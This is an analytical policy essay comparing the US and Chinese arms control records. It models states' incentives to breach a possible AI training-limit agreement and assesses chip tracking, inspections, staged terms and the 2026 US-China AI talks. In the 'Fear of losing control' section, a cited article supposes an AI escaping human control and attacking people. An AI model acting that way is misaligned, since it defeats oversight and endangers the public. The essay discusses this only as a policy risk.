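The U.S. Department of State raises concerns about China's compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention but does not find it in violation. The department assesses that China had an offensive programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s. China joined the convention in 1984, so if this is right, it was in breach for several years. The department also says that Chinese military medical institutions conducted toxin research in 2024 that could have weapons uses, and that it lacks the information to tell whether China ever eliminated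 the old programme. In the same document, it finds Russia and North Korea in violation, so it was willing to make that finding when it thought the evidence sufficient.

China has filed the convention's annual declaration every year since 1989. It has never declared an offensive programme, and its government denies having had one. The State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (November 2025) describes China's part in international arms control as constructive. Without inspections, the declarations and the denial do little to show whether China has had an offensive programme.

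American biodefence research has raised similar questions. In 2001 journalists revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. Some specialists thought the convention forbade this, but the United States called the work defensive. That year it also rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections. Under the State Department's definition, an outside observer could reasonably have recorded a concern about the United States too.

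The grades for biological weapons resemble those for nuclear testing because in both cases states are tempted to gain a secret advantage by breaking a rule that nobody can enforce. The officials involved differ more, since the offensive biological programme, if it existed, belonged to leaders who left office decades ago. Toxin research continues under the current leaders, but it may be lawful.

The dispute over missile exports is about how well Beijing controls Chinese companies. In 2000 China promised the United States that it would not help other countries develop ballistic missiles able to carry nuclear weapons, but Washington has repeatedly sanctioned Chinese firms. *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Hernández and Quinn, 2022) reports that in 2021 Washington penalised three entities for supplying Iran, North Korea and Syria with goods or technology that could assist such missiles.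 The sanctions are documented, but it is much harder to establish whether Beijing ordered the sales, tolerated them or failed to notice them.

The 2025 edition makes no finding against China on missile exports, though the department says some of its findings appear only in secret annexes. If the sales happened because officials would not or could not police profitable firms, the same could happen with AI developers, which justifies a "partly" under pressures. But selling a component abroad brings the state little military benefit, while breaching an AI limit might bring a great deal, so Beijing would have different reasons for allowing each. It probably also valued the export promise less than it would value an AI agreement. Export officials and company managers make most decisions about exports. Intelligence agencies find some shipments and presumably miss others. China made its promise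 directly to Washington.

China has few breaches on record partly because it has promised little. Its policy, quoted in Liang's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (2026), is to keep nuclear forces "at the minimum level required for national security". The policy gives no number, so China could expand its arsenal from about 200 warheads to more than 600, by the American count, without breaking any limit. It also has almost no agreements with Washington on nuclear risks. When it launched a missile from a submarine into the Pacific in July 2026, American officials complained that some countries received two hours' notice at best and others none, as *US Criticizes China Over Nuclear Missile Test in Pacific Ocean* (2026) reports. China said it had given proper notice. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* points out that such notice was voluntary,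 so China committed no breach even if the American account is correct. An AI agreement would be the first deep arms limit that China had accepted from the United States, and no earlier Chinese conduct shows how it would behave under one.

### The American arms control record

The State Department also assesses American compliance, and concludes that the United States met all its arms control obligations in 2024. It says it examines other governments' concerns when it considers them "legitimate". A government's assessment of its own compliance is weak evidence. But the best-known complaint about the United States is that it leaves agreements, and a compliance report would not count withdrawals anyway.

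The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, the INF Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights over members' territory, in 2020. It gave formal notice each time. It accused Russia of violating the last two treaties, and NATO supported the charge that Russia had deployed a missile banned by the INF Treaty. Russia denied that charge. None of the three exits broke a promise in the way a secret nuclear test would.

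For an AI agreement, though, a lawful exit could do as much damage as a breach. The reasons behind the exits also apply to AI. George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty to build defences against countries outside it, with technology in which the United States led. The United States gave Russian cheating as its reason for leaving the INF Treaty, but American officials also complained that China, which the treaty did not bind, had built large numbers of missiles of the kind it banned. The United States has since sent the Philippines a launcher that the INF Treaty would have banned, and in February 2026 it announced plans to increase such deployments.

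Presidents therefore seem most likely to leave an arms treaty when they see a threat from outside the treaty or a technological lead it stops them from using. An AI agreement between Washington and Beijing could face both pressures at once, the first if developers in a third country advanced and the second if American laboratories pulled ahead. The exits therefore get a "yes" in the first column. The officials column also gets a "yes" because a president can withdraw from a treaty without a vote in Congress, and Trump ordered two of these exits himself. The value grade is harder to defend because earlier presidents valued the ABM Treaty but the president who left it did not. The partner grade is the weakest, since all three agreements chiefly concerned Russia, which had fewer economic means of retaliating than China has.

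The Iran nuclear deal of 2015, which limited Iran's nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions, is a worse mark against American reliability. Trump withdrew in May 2018 and restored the sanctions, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. The United States had treated the deal as a political commitment rather than a treaty, so American lawyers could say that the withdrawal broke no binding obligation. In the State Department's own vocabulary, however, a state can fail to adhere to a political commitment, and withdrawing and restoring the sanctions is hard to describe any other way.

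The pressures to leave the Iran deal only partly match those an AI agreement would face. Under the deal, the United States gave up sanctions, not weapons or research of its own. But much of the pressure to leave came from a new president's contempt for his predecessor's agreement, and an AI agreement could easily face the same contempt. China was also a party to the deal, so it experienced the American reversal directly, and Schmidt found that states respond more to their own experience than to other states' experience.

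Neither country withdrew from New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, before it expired on 5 February 2026. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would respect the limits. The United States called the suspension invalid and withheld data and inspections in turn, but says it also kept to the limits. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin proposed that both sides observe the limits for another year after the treaty expired. Donald Trump called this a good idea, but the United States never formally replied, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*.

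After the treaty expired, Russia said it would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. Trump called for a better treaty, and DiNanno said it would have to address China's growing arsenal. An American official said on 17 February that he knew of no informal understanding with Moscow. In November, Trump, Xi and Putin agreed to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, without accepting any new limits.

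Letting a treaty expire breaks no promise, so the end of New START does not count against American reliability. If anything, the treaty counts in its favor, since the United States kept to the limits while Russia was refusing inspections. But American officials again objected to a limit that did not bind China. China's refusal to join three-way talks contributed to the treaty's expiry, and China has a reason to refuse, since the American and Russian arsenals are both much larger than its own.

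In January 2026 Trump also ordered the government to withdraw from 66 international organisations and other bodies, including the UN's climate convention and its register of conventional arms transfers. No other recent government has left nearly as many at one time, but most of the bodies impose few obligations and his administration did not value them. The withdrawals are therefore weak evidence about how he would treat a security agreement that he had negotiated and could present as his own achievement. They are more relevant to what might happen to a technical body set up to run such an agreement once a president lost interest in it. DiNanno (2026) told the Senate that an arms control agreement without verification and enforcement offers only "the illusion of security", which suggests that the present administration would want both.

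The most encouraging episode in the American record is the destruction of its chemical weapons. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States had to destroy its stockpile by 2007. It obtained an extension to 2012, missed that deadline, and finished on 7 July 2023, more than 11 years after the extended deadline. International inspectors verified the destruction. The delays came largely from technical problems, safety rules and local opposition to burning the weapons, and nobody seriously suspected Washington of wanting to keep them.

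The United States was late with an expensive promise but kept it through five presidencies. This offers limited reassurance about AI. The US military no longer wanted the weapons, but it does want advanced AI, so the first grade is "no". The test of value also works in reverse for a kept promise. The US performance would be more reassuring if the convention had mattered less to Washington than an AI agreement would, but nobody can say that it did.

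The convention's rules for industry are a closer precedent for an AI agreement than the destruction of the stockpile. Private plants that handle listed chemicals above set thresholds must declare their activities and admit inspectors, and an AI agreement might require something similar of large data centres. The State Department says that the United States complies with these rules, and the Commerce Department bureau that administers them also controls exports of AI chips. The "partly" under officials is based on this overlap, not on the army's work on the stockpile. China also belongs to the convention and accepts inspections of its chemical industry.

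The American arms control record gives most reason to expect that the United States would leave an agreement openly, after a change of president or the rise of a rival outside the agreement. China's record gives some reason, much of it unproven, to worry about hidden activity where inspectors cannot go. Uneven scrutiny may explain part of this difference. The United States publishes accusations against China every year, and the American press exposes some of its own government's secrets, while Chinese journalists are not free to do the same.

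### Promises about AI itself

A record on AI would be better evidence on all five questions than any of these episodes, but the two governments have hardly begun to make one. Their clearest joint promise, which both governments announced, dates from 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The promise was so light a burden that, in Guzman's terms, keeping it earns little credit. The United States had already adopted the same policy in 2022, and no evidence suggests that Chinese leaders wanted to hand control of their arsenal to AI. The statement does not define control, so giving a commander two minutes to approve a computer's recommendation might count. It also provides for no inspections, so another government would probably not learn of a breach.

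The statement offers a small test of continuity because Biden left office two months later. The Trump administration has not publicly repudiated it, and Bessent's account of the November 2026 talks suggests an interest in something broader. But the lack of a repudiation is weak evidence, since leaving the promise in place imposes no burden on a later president.

The conduct of the United States and China in larger groups is no more revealing about whether they would keep an AI commitment. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which recognised the risks of advanced AI without limiting anyone's work. China signed the statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025 and the United States did not. A year later, at a summit in Spain on military AI, both declined to endorse a list of principles. A government may refuse to sign because it dislikes the terms, or because it takes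 signing seriously enough to avoid promises it does not intend to keep. Neither reason shows whether it would keep a stricter promise it chose to make.

The channel for reporting AI incidents, which the two governments agreed on in September 2026, could produce more useful evidence. Reporting a serious failure would require a government to admit an embarrassing weakness to its main rival. If one did so before the other found out, it would be the first time either had kept a promise on AI to its own disadvantage.

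## How the terms and stakes of an AI agreement change the weight of past conduct

How much a government should worry about its partner's compliance record depends partly on the agreement they sign. A state with a poor record may be safe to deal with if the agreement lets others detect cheating early. If one successful breach could permanently decide the competition, even a good record is less reassuring, because few of the state's earlier promises gave it as much to gain by cheating.

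### Agreements designed for distrust

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is the most detailed proposal for an AI halt, and it assumes that the parties will distrust each other. Aaron Scher and three colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to prevent superintelligence for now. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring above 10<sup>22</sup>. This limit is so severe that developers could not repeat some runs they had finished by 2025. By the estimates the paper cites, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

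The United States and China would not have to take each other's word. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 leading AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips in those facilities. Both governments could also gather their own intelligence, so neither would depend on an international body's judgement. These measures make sense whether or not the governments' distrust of each other is deserved.

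In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Brundage (2025) finds that states could eventually verify rules on AI that uses thousands of high-end chips, using six largely independent methods. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. However, he thinks that researchers must make significant progress before states can be confident in the results. The argument that verification makes trust unnecessary therefore depends on some tools that are not ready yet.

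### Critics who cite the record

The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* makes the most direct appeal to past compliance. It describes China's record of keeping its arms control commitments as poor, and links this to China's long refusal to accept substantive limits and its behaviour in earlier AI talks. It adds that leading Chinese military strategists regard arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they think concessions to Washington hastened the Soviet Union's decline.

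The strategists' writings are evidence of how much China would value an agreement, not of whether it keeps its word. If Chinese leaders think that limits on AI would leave them permanently behind, they have a reason to cheat even if their record is spotless, but they also have a reason not to sign. If they signed anyway, it would presumably be because they wanted something in the terms.

Some American critics argue that Beijing favours arms control for AI because it intends to cheat while American courts hold American companies to the rules. This conflicts with the argument that China's reluctance to accept limits shows bad faith. If refusing limits and seeking them both count as bad faith, nothing China does could reassure anyone, and the critics are no longer learning from its conduct. The point about courts is stronger, and it does not depend on China's past compliance. Chinese regulators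 would offer little resistance to a secret project ordered by the Chinese leadership. American officials would have more to fear from judges and journalists, though classified programmes can escape both for a long time.

The R Street Institute, which opposes signing formal limits, distinguishes treaties that fail because a party leaves from those that fail because a party stays and cheats in secret. It blames both kinds of failure on poor verification and on how little a party loses by defecting. Its example of departure is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships and seemed to work for about a decade before Japan withdrew. Japan's conduct in the 1930s is evidence about treaties that limit a weapon every party wants, though not about the character of the Chinese or American government today. An official may therefore learn more from how such treaties have ended than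 from her partner's trade record.

A Chinese sceptic could build a case against the United States from what its leaders say. Scott Bessent told CNBC in November that the United States "must stay ahead", and Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). Politicians often talk this way without planning to break an agreement. But a president who believed such statements literally would think a lead in AI could be decisive, and that belief makes any limit harder to keep.

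### When a breach could be decisive

Fear for its reputation restrains a state only if others can still hurt it after they find out what it did. Suppose that a state gains *G* from a breach, that others detect the breach with probability *d*, and that the state would then lose cooperation worth *V*. Suppose also that with probability *s* the breach wins a lead so large that retaliation does no harm. If the two chances are independent, the state complies when:

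*G* < *d* × (1 − *s*) × *V*

With invented values of 30 for *G* and 100 for *V*, the result depends on the two probabilities:

| Chance of detection (*d*) | Chance of a decisive lead (*s*) | Expected loss from a breach | What the state does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 40 | Complies |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 25 | Breaks the agreement |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 45 | Complies |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 20 | Breaks the agreement |

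Better detection restores compliance in the third row, but nothing inspectors do can restore it in the last row, because the state expects to be beyond punishment by the time anyone acts.

Reputation affects *V*. If a breach on AI would also damage a state's reputation in trade and security, *V* might be 140 instead of 100. With *d* and *s* both at 0.5, the expected loss would rise from 25 to 35, and the state would comply. But the chance of a decisive lead discounts this extra loss as it does the rest. At *s* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.5, *V* would have to exceed 300 for the state to comply. So even if a breach damages a state's reputation in every issue area, as supporters of a single reputation argue, that damage restrains the state least when it thinks it could win outright.

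This also affects what outsiders can learn from a clean record. In most earlier agreements *s* was close to zero. China, for example, could not have put itself beyond American retaliation by declining to buy soybeans. A state that kept its promises under such agreements has shown only that its gain from breaking them was smaller than *d* × *V*. If outsiders think every gain from zero to that amount is equally likely, and only *s* changes under the new agreement, they should put the chance of compliance at 80 percent when *s* is 0.2 and at 50 percent when it is 0.5. By the same logic, a state that broke an agreement when *s* was zero would break an otherwise identical one at any higher *s*, though real agreements are seldom otherwise identical.

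Like Press's current calculus theory, the formula does not include past conduct. A record is useful only to the extent that it helps outsiders estimate the four quantities.

It is also too simple. A decisive lead would probably be worth more than a small one, so *G* should rise with *s*. If the gain were 60 when *s* is 0.5, even certain detection would not deter cheating, since the expected loss could not exceed 50. But early detection could reduce *s*, because the others could respond before the cheat had won anything. In the table, lowering *s* from 0.5 to 0.2 has much the same effect as raising *d* from 0.5 to 0.9. Inspectors who find a project in its first month may therefore deter more than inspectors who are certain to find it after two years.

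Nobody knows how large *s* is. A government might gain a lead and find that its rival could still sink ships and cut off trade. But compliance depends on how large leaders believe *s* is when they decide whether to comply.

### Fear of losing control

People who think rivals could keep an AI agreement despite their history often argue that breaking it would endanger the violator. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls for Trump and Xi to sign a treaty against developing unsafe AI, partly because an AI beyond human control might attack people. It also warns that countries may sabotage each other's projects for fear that the other side will dominate, an idea it associates with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

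Sabotage would work through the terms already in the formula, by making a decisive lead harder to win. The danger of losing control needs a new one. If a breach has a chance *c* of causing a disaster that costs the breaker *L*, the state complies when:

*G* < *d* × (1 − *s*) × *V* + *c* × *L*

Let *L*, the loss from a disaster, be 1,000, or ten times the value of the cooperation. With *d* and *s* at 0.5, complying was worth 5 less to the state than violating, so a disaster risk above 0.5 percent is enough to make it comply. Even if the state were certain of gaining a decisive lead, a risk above 3 percent would deter it. The new term contains neither *d* nor *s*. A government that feared a disaster this much would comply even in a laboratory that no one monitored, so its partner would have little need to study its past conduct.

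How much this helps depends on what leaders believe. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform people at every task. But leaders, not researchers, would decide whether to comply. In Shenzhen in November, Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). VOA reported that Trump called the technology "almost completely good" but said it has "some bad elements". These public statements do not show how much risk either leader would privately accept.

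The relevant risk is also only the risk that a state's own breach adds, which is smaller if the state expects its rival to cheat anyway. Take *s* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.5, so that the first term is 10. If the rival is complying, a secret project might add 3 percentage points to the chance of disaster, bringing the total to 40, and the state complies. If the rival is already racing, the same project might add only 1 point, bringing the total to 20, and the state joins the race. Elon Musk's behaviour fits this pattern. He builds AI despite calling it a fundamental risk to civilisation, and Scher and colleagues note that he has said the race would happen without him.

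So a partner's record still matters when both governments share a fear. The fear gives each government a reason to comply as long as it expects the other to, and that expectation depends partly on the other's record.

A breach could also bring a useful advantage with little risk of anyone losing control of the AI. A government might exceed the limits slightly to get a better system for breaking into computers and judge, perhaps correctly, that it could control that system. For such a breach *c* is small, so the agreement would have to rely on detection.

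### What inspection can replace

Every method of verification is meant to raise *d*, and having several helps. Suppose each of Brundage's six methods would catch a secret project 30 percent of the time, independently of the others. At least one would then catch it 88 percent of the time. With *s* at 0.5, the state in the example complies if the chance of detection is above 60 percent, so the six methods would be enough even though each would usually miss the project.

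The result depends on which weaknesses the methods share. The three methods that involve chips cannot help if nobody knows where the chips are, and the methods that involve people may work poorly where staff are afraid to talk.

| Assumption (all figures invented) | Chance that at least one method detects the project |
|---|---|
| All six methods catch it 30% of the time | 88% |
| As above, but there is a 40% chance that the project uses chips nobody has located | 79% |
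| As in the second row, and each method that relies on people catches it only 5% of the time | 48% |

In the last case the state would cheat. The drop from 79 to 48 percent shows why the methods that rely on people deserve as much attention as the hardware. It also gives outsiders a reason to look at how a government treats its whistleblowers.

The terms of an agreement can reduce a partner's reliance on the record in several ways, and each has gaps:

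| Term | What partners no longer have to take on trust | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection of declared data centres | How the state uses the chips there | Sites that it did not declare |
| Tracking of AI chips | Whether it has large clusters elsewhere | Chips that left the supply chain unrecorded, or came from factories outside the system |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Whether known researchers do forbidden work | Small teams and frightened staff |
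| Staged obligations | Whether it keeps the early promises | Its conduct when the stakes are highest |
| Notice before exit | Whether it will leave overnight | An exit without notice, and what follows a lawful one |

The gap in chip tracking is already visible. Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reports that Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, told a congressional hearing in early December that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing the company's chips. American export controls have given Chinese buyers a reason to hide such purchases. They have also encouraged Chinese companies to use domestic chips, and Alibaba says it is training the next version of its main model on its own chips. An inspector would have to find the smuggled chips and get into Chinese factories.

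Research is harder to monitor than hardware, but Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, because they expect better algorithms to make a model trained at a given scale more capable each year. Because of the same progress, a limit that required governments to give up little at signing could forbid something very valuable five years later, and they might have to lower it to keep it effective. Each side would need to predict whether the other would keep to the original limits and whether it would accept tighter ones.

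Detection also deters cheating only if the other party acts on it. The formula assumes that a state caught cheating always loses the cooperation, but a partner that benefits from the agreement may prefer to accept a weak excuse. If the partner would end the agreement only half the time, a detection rate of 0.9 is equivalent to one of 0.45. With *s* at 0.5, the expected loss falls to 22.5 and the state cheats. American silence about the early Soviet radars may have weakened deterrence in this way. Verification therefore makes a reputation for reliability less important, but not a reputation for resolve.

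### Stages and exits

Staging an agreement can build a compliance record where none exists, but the record may not predict later compliance, because the early steps may be easy for everyone. Scher and colleagues include a version of their agreement that begins with modest steps and works up to the full halt. Suppose the first stage offers a gain of only 5 from cheating and no chance of a decisive lead. With *d* at 0.5 and *V* at 100, the expected loss from cheating is 50, so every government complies, including one that will cheat at the last stage, when the gain is 30 and *s* is 0.5. Complying at the first stage therefore does not help predict compliance at the last, as in Sobel's models.

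Stages are more useful for building verification. If inspectors spend the early years finding chips and learning how to check their use, *d* might be 0.9 by the time the stakes are high, and the same government would comply. Each side would also see how the other treats inspectors. If one state obstructs them while little is at stake, its partner is warned early enough to leave the agreement without losing much.

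The American record most strongly suggests a danger of open withdrawal, which a notice period addresses. The ABM and INF treaties both required six months' notice. How much this protects the other parties depends on how quickly the withdrawing state can do what the treaty prohibited. Japan announced in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, but its first new battleship, the *Yamato*, entered service seven years later, so the other naval powers had time to build their own.

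An AI developer that had kept its chips and staff could start a large training run on the day the withdrawal notice expired. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. That lead is no longer than the notice period in the old treaties. Six months' notice would let the other side prepare its own restart, but a departing state with better chips or methods would still have an advantage. China might therefore reasonably fear an American exit, even if the United States had kept the agreement scrupulously until then.

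These terms, if agreed between two governments, would not restrain a third. Scher and colleagues think that without global enforcement, an agreement between the United States and China would hold only until the next closest developer caught up, probably within a couple of years, so both governments could comply fully and still find the agreement not worth keeping.

### Where the talks stand in December 2026

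Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). CISS, a centre at Tsinghua University, had held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution since 2019. The first official round took place in September, as part of the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the round.

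After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments announced the continuing dialogue and the incident channel in almost identical texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House promised the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese version says "in November". By mid-November neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

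On 16 November, three days before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and the Chinese government objected. The meeting was friendly. In its account, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* noted that the leaders announced no major breakthrough. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on some "joint guardrails". Bessent described one on military AI, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that it has no published procedure for checking compliance.

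The next round of the US-China AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (UDN). On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described it as forthcoming in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), and proposed that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. It is unclear whether the round took place. Neither government appears to have published an account of it by early December, which could mean either that it was quietly postponed or that it produced nothing to announce.

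If the round did not happen, the two governments failed to keep the first dated promise they had made to each other about AI. That would be a small matter, since officials postpone meetings for all sorts of reasons, and it would be better evidence of how busy or annoyed they were than of whether they would honour a limit on training.

It may matter more that the AI talks are part of the trade consultations. The same officials handle tariffs, export controls and AI, so a dispute over chips could stop the AI talks even if neither side had changed its mind about the other's reliability. This arrangement also makes it easy to punish a breach in one area with penalties in another. The current trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump and Xi expect to meet again before then, at the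 G20 summit in Miami in December.
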